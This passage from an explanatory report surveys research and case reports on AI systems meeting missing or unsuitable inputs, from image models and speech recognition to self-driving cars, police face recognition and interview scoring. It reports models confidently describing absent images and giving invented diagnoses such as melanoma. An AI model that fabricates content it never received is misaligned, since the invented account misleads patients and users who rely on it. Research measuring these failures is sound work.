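The tested models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described the absent images more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas licence plate number and reported exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked which celestial object a picture showed, GPT-4.1 answered Saturn, Gemini 3 Pro answered Mars and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the Moon, and each supported its answer with features it claimed to see.

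The rates rose when the researchers added a short instruction, of a kind common in evaluations, to base statements on the visual evidence. Most models then gave confident descriptions 90–100% of the time. The instruction implies that there is visual evidence, even though it looks like a safeguard. The companies' consumer chat products reported that the visual input was missing more often than the same models did through the programming interface. This difference disappeared when the prompt included the line "Number of attachments: 1". A real application could produce such a line if it counted an attachment that later failed to load.

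In a second experiment, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe an image and give a final diagnosis, but supplied no image. The prompts covered a skin mole, an electrocardiogram, a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide, and they ran each one 200 times with different random seeds. "Normal" was among the most frequent single results, as was a category that pooled refusals, empty replies and statements that no image was present. Diagnoses of disease together outnumbered both, and they included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

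Every prompt falsely stated that one image was attached, and asking for a "final diagnosis" encourages the model to give one. The experiment tested only one model. It shows that a failed upload can lead to a cancer diagnosis, but the frequencies apply only to prompts like these.

### Later models and better judges

Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, tested 14 models, some of them newer, on 19,004 pairs of images and questions. Each question appeared with its own image, with a different image from the same field, with an image from another field, and with a black rectangle. They report mirages as a share of all pairs. A quarter of the pairs were sound, so a model that answered everything would score 75%. Multiplying their figures by 4/3 gives the share of unsuitable images that a model accepted:

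| Model | Plain question | Asked to classify the image first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 15% |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 24% |
| BLIP2-OPT-2.7B | 100% | 100% |

The two columns measure slightly different things. For plain questions, a judge model looked for signs of uncertainty in the response, while in the other condition the researchers used the model's own label for the image. But the stronger models improved too much for the scoring difference alone to explain. These models could often recognise an unsuitable image but did not mention it unless the prompt asked. BLIP2, a much older and smaller model, labelled every image as suitable. Phi-3.5-Vision had a low mirage rate because it labelled nearly everything unsuitable, and it was right on only 48% of the pairs.

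A judge that reads only the response cannot distinguish a description of an invented image from an accurate description of the wrong image. If someone asks about a lung scan but supplies a photograph of a street, the judge counts "the image shows a busy street" as a mirage because it expresses no uncertainty.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, gave their judge a caption of the image that the model had received. They tested ten open models on 1,000 questions, again with one suitable and three unsuitable images each. The models accepted between 45% and 88% of the unsuitable images under this judge, and between 70% and 98% under a judge that read only the responses. Even with the captions, the judge flagged too many responses. On 420 responses labelled by people, it caught 96% of the mirages, but only about 60% of the responses it flagged were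 mirages.

In the same study, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model with the lowest rate, gave unsupported answers most often for black images (74%), followed by wrong images from the same field (38%) and wrong images from another field (24%). The overall rate was lower for larger versions of the model, falling from 45% at 7 billion parameters to 39% at 32 billion and 28% at 72 billion.

### Accuracy that survives without the image

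A model that invents a description of a missing image can still answer the question correctly. Asadi and colleagues gave four leading models six standard tests of visual understanding, with and without the images. Without the images, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. The counts reported for GPT-5.1 on three of the tests make it possible to correct for guessing, which alone gives 20% accuracy on a five-option test and 25% on a four-option test.

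| Test | Without images | With images | Share kept | Share kept above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy, five options) | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine, five options) | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects, four options) | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |

The last column gives the ratio of the two accuracies after subtracting the guessing rate from each. For MicroVQA, that is (43.8 − 20) ÷ (61.5 − 20), or 57%. Guessing accounts for part of the headline figure, but roughly half of GPT-5.1's accuracy above the guessing rate did not require the images.

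The questions themselves contain clues to the answers. To test how much these clues help, the researchers trained a small text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 chest X-ray questions from the ReXVQA data set, with the images removed. On held-out questions from the same source, the model scored higher than the leading vision-language models and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%.

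How much accuracy models keep without visual input varies widely between tests. *MedQA-MM* (2026) reports that 13 configurations of open models averaged 62.6% on medical questions with full input and 54.0% from the text alone. In *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), replacing medical images with black ones brought accuracy on one benchmark close to the guessing level of 23.8%. The most recent model in these experiments, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6% on the 522 visual tasks of *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) and 6.6% with the pictures and videos removed. It passed only four tasks on all three blind attempts, and most of its other successes were lucky guesses on questions with two possible answers. A low blind score does not mean that the model reported the missing picture. When asked whether a rower had passed in front of or behind another boat, it confidently answered "behind" and then gave the opposite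 answer on the later attempts.

Ahmed and colleagues found the same spread within one experiment, in which five commercial and open models answered questions with the image removed. Average accuracy fell from 89% to 12% on questions about scanned documents, but only from 60% to 57% on microscopy questions. The models were also more likely to decline the document questions, where text alone is of little help. One of the five, GPT-5.5, returned nothing for 79% of the questions without images. These empty replies, which Ahmed and colleagues did not count as declining, make its results hard to interpret.

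Asadi and colleagues tried to repair MicroVQA by removing every question that any of three models answered correctly without the images. This discarded 77% of the test, but that figure overstates how many questions contain clues to the answer, because models can also guess correctly. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on about 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³).

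In *OPENMEDREASON*, Baghbanzadeh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) present a medical reasoning test called OpenMedReason-Bench. They used a language model to write questions that were meant to be impossible to answer from the text alone. When they replaced the images with blank ones and retested five models, all five lost about a quarter of their accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 72.0% to 54.9%, and GPT-5 mini from 67.7% to 50.4%.

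They also scored the written reasoning against a checklist of image observations, medical facts and steps that link the two. Without the images, these scores fell by 30–51%, and for every model they fell more than accuracy did. The score for medical facts fell least, by 19–26%, while the score for image observations fell by 41–76%. Checking the reasoning therefore reveals a missing image better than checking the answer. One weakness of the design is that GPT-5 mini helped to write the questions and checklists, marked the results and was one of the five models tested. A second judge from another company ranked the models in the same order when the images were present.

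### Why models answer anyway

Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 on questions with the images missing, comparing its answers when the prompt didn't mention this with its answers when the prompt disclosed it and asked for a best guess. Accuracy was lower with disclosure on all three tests. On MMMU-Pro, the model did better without disclosure in 23 of 30 subjects, worse in five and equally well in two. The researchers infer that the model works in two modes, a cautious one when it is told to guess and another that exploits hidden patterns in the questions. The result shows that testing a model with a prompt that asks it to guess underestimates how many questions it can answer without images. It is weaker evidence for two modes, because the added text also asked for a written reason and GPT-5.1 was the only model compared.

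In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) recorded two open models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes an input, while the models answered questions with the image present. They labelled a response "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in much the same words when they took the image away, and "non-mirage-like" if it instead objected to the missing image.

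They then trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to predict the label from the activations. To stop the probes from relying on a question's topic, they reworded each question four times and looked for pairs of wordings with the same image but opposite labels. On radiology questions, a probe trained on one layer's activations reached 75% accuracy for one model and 72% for the other, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier given only the words of the responses reached 62% and 59%.

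Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that two processes produce mirages. In one, the model answers from clues in the text, and in the other it forms something like an internal picture and answers from that. Their main evidence is that the probes worked best on radiology questions, whose text gives few clues. They call this explanation a hypothesis, and they did not alter any activations to see whether the answers changed. The labels are also uncertain, because a model that uses an image properly may still give the same answer without it if the image happens to confirm the most likely answer.

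Training offers an explanation that is easier to test. A model learns by reducing its loss, a penalty that grows as the model assigns a lower probability to the right answer. Ahmed and colleagues compare the best possible model that uses images with the best possible model that ignores them. The difference in their average loss is

L(ignores images) − L(uses images) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

Here A is the answer, Q the question and V the image, and H measures uncertainty about the answer. The right-hand side is the information that the image adds once the question is known. Suppose that, for a set of yes/no questions, the text alone makes one answer 90% likely and the image always determines the answer. The uncertainty without the image is 0.47 bits, compared with one bit for a coin toss, so a model that ignores the image misses 0.47 bits of information per question. If the text makes one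 answer 99% likely, this falls to 0.08 bits, and training does little to make a model use the image.

Mirages also occur partly because ordinary training sets contain no blank or mismatched images, so the loss never penalises an invented answer to one. Ahmed and colleagues tested this by training copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B further on different sets of examples. On their development questions, further training on valid images alone raised accuracy from 49% to 56%, but it also raised the mirage rate from 45% to 96%. Adding black images paired with a reply that declined to answer eliminated mirages on black images, but the model still gave unsupported answers for 92% of mismatched images.

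Adding both kinds of wrong image as well brought the overall rate down to 6%, but the model then failed to answer 22% of the questions that came with a valid image, up from 2%. Teaching it to refuse unanswerable text questions about valid images left the mirage rate at 77%. For this model at least, the cause therefore lies largely in which faulty inputs the training data include, and learning to decline one kind does not reliably carry over to another.

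### Silence in speech recognition

In speech recognition, input is missing when a speaker pauses and the recording continues. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) studied OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper as it stood in 2023 and found that about 1% of its transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. Of these invented passages, 38% were harmful, for example because they described violence or falsely implied that the text came from an authority.

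The recordings came from people with aphasia, a disorder that impairs speech, and from a comparison group. Invented text was more common for speakers whose recordings contained a larger share of time without speech. This is an association in natural recordings, and people who pause for longer may also speak differently in other ways. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment in which they gave Whisper sounds that contained no speech. Whisper still returned text, and certain phrases recurred often. It seems to produce stock phrases when there is no speech to transcribe.

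### Unsuitable images

*MedObvious* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 17 vision-language models could spot faults in medical images that a clinician would notice before attempting a diagnosis. Each of the 1,880 tasks shows a grid of four or nine images. In 1,175 tasks, one image does not belong because it shows another part of the body, comes from another type of scanner, has the wrong orientation or has some other obvious fault. In the other 705, all the images are consistent and the right response is that nothing is wrong.

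The best model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged 63.2%, compared with 88.4% for a human expert. These averages combine results for the five question formats with results for faulty and consistent grids, so they are not simple shares of tasks. The separate figures for the two kinds of grid are more informative:

| Model | Right on grids with a fault | Right on consistent grids |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75.4% | 25.6% |
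| GPT-4o | 68.0% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.9% | 2.9% |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 44.6% | 64.1% |
| Human expert | 89.4% | 95.7% |

Qwen3-VL-8B reported a fault in nearly every consistent grid, so much of its success on the faulty ones may come from always picking something. In the experiments with missing images, models trusted the input too much, whereas here several models reported faults in inputs that had none. The form of the question may explain both errors, because asking for a diagnosis implies that the image is usable, and asking for the odd one out implies that there is one.

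Most models did worse on grids of nine images than on grids of four. Khan and colleagues conclude that models do not compare all the images systematically, but guessing also scores lower on the larger grid. Because "none" is an extra option, a random guess is right one time in five with four images and one time in ten with nine.

MedObvious covers only part of the problem of unsuitable inputs, because it tests whether images are consistent with each other and not whether they suit a particular system. A model would be right to report no fault in a grid of four hand X-rays, even though none of them belongs in a system that checks chests. Most of the models tested are also small or from earlier generations, so the scores are weak evidence of how the strongest systems of late 2026 would perform.

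A related test changes the text and keeps the image. *Medical-Checklist* (Limanond, Suganuma and Okatani, 2026) pairs each medical image with two captions, one correct and one with a single medical term replaced at random. One false caption calls a plain chest X-ray an arteriography, which is an X-ray of arteries. None of the four specialised medical models tested could tell the correct caption from the false one as reliably as the researchers thought basic medical knowledge should allow.

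Models can also answer poorly when the input is valid. In *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on images of rare but genuine anatomy, each matched with a typical image. Mean accuracy was 71% on the typical images and 28% on the rare ones. When shown a hand with more than five fingers, the models answered "five" in 74% of cases. Three medical students averaged 83% on the rare images, so the relevant anatomy was visible. These images fall outside the models' scope, but a clinic would want the system to handle them.

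Mayer and colleagues also offered leading models the option "Unsure". The models chose it for 3.1% of the typical images and 2.5% of the rare ones, so they were no more likely to express uncertainty about the images they usually got wrong. For the rare images, they usually gave the most likely answer instead of the one the image showed, much as models did when the pictures were missing.

### Questions that have no answer

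Text-only language models can also receive faulty inputs, such as questions that nobody could answer as posed. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 data sets of questions that a model should decline to answer. Some questions have no known answer, some leave out necessary information, and others rest on a false premise, depend on opinion or need more recent facts than the model has. For example, a maths problem might ask when two trains meet without giving the speed of one of them.

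They tested 20 leading models of the time and found that larger models were hardly better at withholding an answer. Models given extra training in step-by-step reasoning were worse by 24% on average, even on mathematics and science, which much of that training covered. This fits the explanation from the image experiments. Reasoning training typically rewards a correct final answer to a problem that has one, so a model is seldom rewarded for objecting to the problem. A carefully written prompt made models decline a larger share of questions but did not fully correct the failure. Similarly, asking vision-language models to classify the image first reduced mirages but did not eliminate them.

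The questions in AbstentionBench vary more than blank images do. No one can answer the train problem without the missing speed, but a question that depends on opinion may deserve a reply that sets out several views. A low score can therefore reflect disagreement about what makes an answer helpful, as well as a failure to notice a fault in the question.

### Images and prompts prepared in the wrong way

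Data can also be prepared differently in use than it was for training, a problem called training-serving skew. Preparing images usually includes resizing them, putting the colour channels in a fixed order and rescaling the brightness values. A mistake in any of these steps can make the system fail without raising an error.

Many image models expect brightness values that software has divided by 255, reduced by an average and divided by a measure of spread. With commonly used settings for the red channel, a mid-grey value of 128 becomes

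(128 ÷ 255 − 0.485) ÷ 0.229 ≈ 0.07

If the software skips the division by 255, a grey pixel's red value of 128 becomes (128 − 0.485) ÷ 0.229, or about 557. No red value in training was above 2.3.

Swapping the red and blue channels is harder to notice, because every pixel value stays in the normal range. The effect depends on the image. A red stop sign becomes blue, and a model that relies on colour may misread it, but an X-ray stored as three identical channels does not change if the swap happens before rescaling.

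*ML-EXray* (Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that compares a model's data at each step on a phone or other small device with data from a correct reference version. The tool can detect errors in data preparation, as well as faults that arise when engineers compress a model or run it on different hardware. Correcting the faults improved model performance by up to 30%. That figure is the maximum across several kinds of fault, so it does not measure the typical effect of a wrong colour order or a missed rescaling. It also comes from image models of 2021, and newer models trained on more varied pictures may tolerate some of these errors better.

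For language models, the nearest equivalent to image preparation is the template that arranges a question and its examples into a prompt. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed details such as spacing, separators and capital letters while keeping the content the same. The largest difference in accuracy they found between formats was 76 percentage points, for LLaMA-2-13B, an open model that is now old, on prompts that included a few worked examples.

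Format still matters in more recent tests. In *MedObvious*, MedGemma 1.5 found the odd image in 86.1% of tasks when it could state the position freely, but in only 23.6% when it had to choose from a list. Lingshu-7B scored 79.5% when choosing a description from a list and 26.8% when writing one. These pairs of formats differ in difficulty as well as layout, so the gaps do not measure the effect of layout alone. Ahmed and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by adding an instruction to answer directly and changing nothing else. The mirage rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B doubled from 45% to 90%. An engineer who added such a line just to keep answers short would also remove most of the warnings that an image is missing.

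### From a laboratory rate to a rate in use

None of these experiments can show how often faults occur in practice, because the researchers chose the share of faulty inputs. Miah and colleagues made 75% of their inputs unsuitable, and note that their mirage rate rises and falls with that share. Suppose a hospital sends 100,000 image questions to a model in a year and 20 images fail to load. If the rates in Miah and colleagues' plain-question test applied to failed uploads, Claude Opus 4.8 would answer about 15 of the 20 as if nothing were wrong, and GPT-5.4 about 19. If 2,000 images failed, the figures would be about 1,530 and 1,940. In this example, the number of failed images affects the results much more than the choice of model does, and only the hospital's records could show that number.

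The share of faulty inputs matters just as much for a model that often reports faults in good inputs. In MedObvious, 62.5% of the grids contain a fault. If only one image set in 100 did, and Gemini 2.0 Flash performed as it did in the test, 10,000 sets would include 100 faulty ones, of which it would correctly identify about 75. It would also wrongly report a fault in about 7,400 of the 9,900 good ones.

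Real faults also tend to come in clusters. A broken connection can strip the images from every request for an hour, and a wrong colour order affects every picture until someone corrects the code. Hospital staff might soon notice a hundred strange reports in one afternoon, but they could mistake the same number spread over a year for ordinary errors.

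## Case reports: what went wrong in individual deployments

A good case report shows how one bad input led to harm by tracing what the designers assumed, what the system received, what the software did with it and what people did next. Hospital records could show how often images fail to load, but they would not show this sequence. Case reports cannot establish how often such failures happen, because cases become public when somebody is hurt, sues or looks for a fault, and nobody counts the times when a similar input did no harm. A report's reliability also depends on who reconstructed the events. A safety board with a vehicle's data logs can time events to a tenth of a second, whereas a lawsuit presents one side's allegations.

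### A pedestrian away from a crosswalk: Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with experimental self-driving software hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's recorded data from Uber. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last ten seconds before the crash.

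The software labelled each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and from a typical goal for that kind of object in that place. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, the goal was to continue along the lane. The software assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, and it treated anything labelled "other" as stationary. Whenever a label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. The design therefore depended on recognising an object early and keeping the same label for it.

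The missing goal did not make the crossing impossible to predict. The software might still have predicted it from the woman's movement if it had continuously labelled her a pedestrian, but it never gave her that label. The road was dry and street lights lit it, and the system reported no sensor faults. Its labels changed as follows:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
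| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

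Each new label left the software with only one position, which is not enough to calculate a speed. At a walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, the woman would have moved about 3.6 metres between 5.2 and 2.6 seconds before impact, roughly the width of a lane. The software had recorded this movement but no longer used it. When a label lasted long enough to build up a new history, the software used the goal attached to "vehicle" or "bicycle" and predicted a path along the road, although she was walking across it.

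The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard and the human operator was supposed to take over, but she received no alert that the delay had begun. When the second ended, the software calculated that its maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision. It was designed in that situation only to sound an alert and slow the car gradually.

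The earlier confusion used up the time in which the car could have stopped, according to a rough calculation from the recorded speeds. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, but took 1.4 seconds to reach full braking because it limited sudden changes. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres from the point of collision and needed about 42 metres to stop. At 1.2 seconds, it was about 22 metres away and needed about 40. Removing the one-second delay would therefore not have prevented the collision unless Uber had also relaxed the braking limits.

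The car hit the woman at 39 mph. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators, Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, argue that everyone expected an experimental system to fail, so the important failure was in the safety measures around it. They go too far in calling Uber's safety culture the official cause, since the NTSB put the operator's distraction first. But their main point is sound, and it means the crash is limited evidence about inputs. The crash would not have happened without the software's failure, but an attentive operator could probably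 still have avoided it or made it less severe.

The situation was inside the operating domain. Uber's rules for testing in Tempe excluded highways, heavy rain and snow, but not darkness, and the car was on an approved route. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber's training prepared them for it. Uber's written limits permitted testing in a situation that its rules for predicting paths handled badly.

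A monitor on the software's own labels might have helped. One object's label switched repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" in about a second, and a program can detect that as a fault without identifying the object. Input validation would not have helped, because every sensor reading was valid. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, to allow pedestrians to be assigned the goal of crossing anywhere, and to brake without the earlier delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, at about 88 metres, and braked in time. This is good evidence that the changes address this chain of events, but Uber ran the simulation itself and knew which crash the software had to avoid.

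### Sketches, edited photographs and lookalikes in police searches

A police face recognition search starts with a probe image, a picture of the person the police want to identify. The software converts the face into numbers, compares them with numbers from a database of mugshots or driving-licence photographs, and returns the most similar faces with a score for each. The method assumes that the probe is a reasonably clear photograph of the wanted person, and it can succeed only if the database also contains that person.

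A face recognition search is designed for a photo of the person being sought, but police have deliberately used photos of other people. In April 2017, a shop camera in New York recorded someone reportedly stealing beer, but the image was badly pixelated and a search returned no useful matches. A detective thought the suspect looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so detectives searched with a clear photo of Harrelson. They chose a face from the results, and police eventually arrested that person. The person may have been the thief, but the search showed only that they looked like Harrelson.

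In other substitutions described in New York Police Department (NYPD) presentations, detectives pasted a model's lips over a suspect's mouth, copied one half of a face to fill in the missing half, and merged photographs of two people into one. The software cannot distinguish the suspect's own features from borrowed ones, so a high score may reflect the borrowed parts.

By 2019 at least half a dozen US police departments permitted face recognition searches with artists' sketches. In a 2013 experiment, researchers used a commercial program to compare sketches with 10,000 photographs and kept the 200 closest faces for each sketch. The right person was among the 200 4.1% of the time for one type of sketch and 6.7% for another. Picking 200 photographs at random would have succeeded 2% of the time. A search that misses the right person still returns 200 faces, and a detective who reviews them has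 only the sketch to compare them with.

A minimum standard for image quality would stop some of these searches, but not the one that used Harrelson's photograph, which was sharp and well lit. Preventing that search would take a rule about where the picture came from, such as a requirement that every part of the face come from a photograph of the suspect.

A blurred picture of the person police are looking for is a less obvious mismatch. In April 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams on suspicion of exposing himself to a woman in a Manhattan building. According to ZME Science, a face recognition search based on grainy security video had linked him to the incident. The Legal Aid Society (2025) found that the NYPD's Facial Identification Section had searched first and reported no match to a detective. A few hours later, the same detective recorded a possible match from a separate unit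 in the Intelligence Division.

Williams was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man the police wanted (Cranmore, 2025, *Man's wrongful arrest puts NYPD's use of facial recognition tech under scrutiny*). He spent two days in jail, and the charges lasted until July. The NYPD disputes that the software was the sole reason for the arrest. A police spokesperson also cited the victim's identification of Williams, his employment at Amazon and his questioning, but confirmed that police never asked Amazon who the real delivery driver was (K97 FM, 2025, *Black Man Wrongfully Jailed After NYPD Facial Recognition Error*).

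The first unit's report of no match should have been a warning. The second unit may have had good reason to search again, such as access to other photographs. But searching more photographs raises the chance that a stranger will resemble a blurred face. Comparing height and weight would have caught the error.

The case of Robert Dillon, whom Florida police arrested in August 2024, shows in more detail how an image can degrade. This account comes from his side of a lawsuit that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) announced in June 2026. According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), a man tried to lure a child out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach in November 2023. An officer used his phone to photograph the security footage as it played on a computer screen. His pictures were low-resolution and showed a partly shadowed face turned away from the camera.

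The complaint alleges that a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office searched with these pictures, or others of similar quality, without checking whether they were good enough. The investigating officer's notes record the result as "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away. A similarity score of 93% does not mean a 93% chance that two pictures show the same person. Florida's shared police database held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. If only one stranger's photograph in a million scored at least as high as Dillon's, a search of the whole database would return about 38 strangers, even if the real suspect was not in it.

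Police next showed the restaurant manager six photographs, and she said she was "100% percent sure" that Dillon was the man. The ACLU argues that her identification only repeated the software's error. The software had selected Dillon because he resembled the suspect, while police choose the other faces in such a line-up because they resemble the candidate, so an innocent lookalike will usually be the closest match to the witness's memory. The argument is persuasive, and it explains how one poor image can produce what look like two independent pieces of evidence.

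Dillon spent a night in jail and faced months of prosecution before the charges were dropped. According to the complaint, the officer had access to the original footage and could have sent a proper copy. Licence-plate cameras had also not recorded Dillon's vehicles in the county around the date of the incident, and the manager had described the suspect as a regular customer. The warrant application included none of this. A court has yet to test these allegations, and the claims about the search itself rest largely on what Dillon's lawyers believe happened.

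The sheriff's office has described its scores differently. In a statement published by Action News Jax about Jalil Richardson, another man its officers arrested after a face recognition search, the office called the score "a probability rating" of how similar the patterns in two photographs are. It also acknowledged that image quality and the angle of the face can alter the score. These claims support one point in Dillon's argument, that a score that varies with image quality is hard to interpret without knowing the quality.

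A written policy does not guarantee that police will use face recognition properly either. Jacksonville Beach's rules already described search results as "strictly investigative leads", but did not set a standard for probe images or list the evidence officers must gather before an arrest. A similar policy is at issue in Kentucky, where a detective allegedly relied on a face recognition match alone to arrest a man for cheque fraud. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reported that a federal judge allowed the man's lawsuit to proceed in November 2026. The judge held that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

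Dillon's lawyers count 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed incorrect face recognition results. That number is not enough to calculate an error rate. The NYPD alone recorded 2,878 arrests after face recognition searches between October 2011 and April 2017, and its tally for the same period lists five misidentifications among 3,817 possible matches. Such tallies include only the mistakes that someone discovered. A mistake is easier to discover when the suspect has an alibi 300 miles away than when he lives near the crime and was at home alone.

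### German speech in an English interview test

In 2021, reporters at MIT Technology Review tested MyInterview and Curious Thing, two tools that score job interviews. They advertised a fake job for an office administrator and researcher on both platforms, as *Danke for the Interview* describes, and one of the reporters, Hilke Schellmann, applied for it.

The tools were designed for applicants who would speak English and answer the questions. Schellmann did both in her first Curious Thing interview and scored 8.5 out of 9 for English competency. She then repeated the interview, reading aloud from the German Wikipedia article on psychometrics instead of answering. Gizmodo Australia reports that she scored 6 out of 9, and got the same score when she tried again. MyInterview gave her German interview 73%.

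Something in the German recordings lowered her scores on Curious Thing. But a scale for English competency has no value that means "this is not English", so the tool gave a middling result even though the recordings broke its assumption that the speaker would use English. The X-ray classifier has a similar limitation, because it has to divide 100% among its permitted labels. There is a partial explanation for MyInterview's result. Downes, in *We tested AI interview tools. This is what we found*, quotes the article as saying that the tool "pulled personality traits from her voice". If tone affects the result, a recording can receive a score even when its words make no sense as answers. Downes also notes the concern that intonation is not a reliable guide to personality.

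The test broke two assumptions at once, because the speech was in the wrong language and did not answer the questions. If Schellmann had done a third interview, reading an unrelated article in English, the result could have shown which mattered more. The evidence also comes from only one speaker and one language. German shares many sounds and technical words with English, so a recording in Mandarin might have scored quite differently.

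No applicant lost a job in the test, but with real applicants, a recruiter might see only the score and use it to decide whom to meet. Neither tool's score gave an employer any reason to listen to the recording. An automatic language check before scoring, or a recruiter listening to a few seconds of the recording, would probably have caught the German.

### A robotaxi that detected the flood: Waymo, 2026

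On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied driverless taxi operated by Waymo approached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which contains Waymo's account to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, states that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and then "proceeded at reduced speed".

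The car recognised the hazard but chose the wrong response. The design evidently assumed that slowing down was enough. The recall report describes the defect as a tendency to "slow but not stop" on faster roads, but the field for its cause is blank. Waymo may have wanted to prevent cars from stopping in fast traffic for harmless puddles, which would resemble Uber's worry about false alarms, but Waymo's account neither confirms nor rules this out.

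An unoccupied Waymo car entered a flooded lane in San Antonio in late April and ended up in a creek, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. Waymo suspended service there and recalled 3,791 of its driving systems.

Waymo's description of its remedy shows that the flood was inside the system's operating domain, and the system handled it badly. On the day of the incident, the company changed its "approved scope of operation" to exclude additional conditions with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads, which means it had permitted those conditions until then. Waymo decides where its own cars may go, whereas a driver can switch on a driver-assistance system on a road it was not designed for.

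The interim remedy, weather-related restrictions and map changes, keeps cars away from places that are likely to flood but does not change what a car does when it reaches water. The regulator's letter to Waymo, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), noted that the company was still developing a final remedy and required it to file a description of one.

The interim remedy's weakness became clear on 20 May, when an empty Waymo car got stuck on a flooded street in Atlanta. TechCrunch's *Waymo pauses Atlanta service as its robotaxis keep driving into floods* (2026) cites local reports that the car drove through the water and was stuck for about an hour. Waymo said that the car "encountered a flooded road and stopped". Both accounts can be true, since the car could have stopped after entering the water, but Waymo's suggests that the car was much more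 in control.

A passenger also told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that her Waymo taxi got stuck in a flooded car park and a company agent had to reverse it out. About 15 minutes later, she said, it drove into a flooded road at normal speed. If she is right, the car did not slow down, which would be a different failure from the one in the recall report.

Waymo replied that the Atlanta storm was unpredicted, that the flooding began before the authorities issued a flash-flood advisory, and that official alerts are only one of the inputs to its weather monitoring. This is a fair explanation of why the restrictions failed, but it also shows why they could not be a complete solution. The newspaper asked how a car would respond to a flood not caused by weather, such as one from a burst water main, and Waymo did not answer. A car that reliably stopped before reaching deep water could handle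 floods from either cause.

Waymo also paused its services in Dallas and Houston ahead of severe weather (Tolomia, 2026, *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service*). The recall report puts the share of systems with the defect at 100%, which means that all of them needed the remedy, not that every car would drive into every flood. Estimating the risk that a car would do so requires knowing how many flooded roads the cars had met, including those where they stopped or turned round safely.

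Redrawing the domain is even less of a solution for other hazards. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that Waymo issued the recall in June after some cars had driven past ramp-closure signs. On 30 November, Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the company had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because robotaxis had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo can keep its cars off freeways while it works on the software, as it did for a time in May. But police may direct traffic on any street at any hour, so a car that drives in a city has to recognize and follow their hand signals.

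## How common input problems are: safety reports and practitioner interviews

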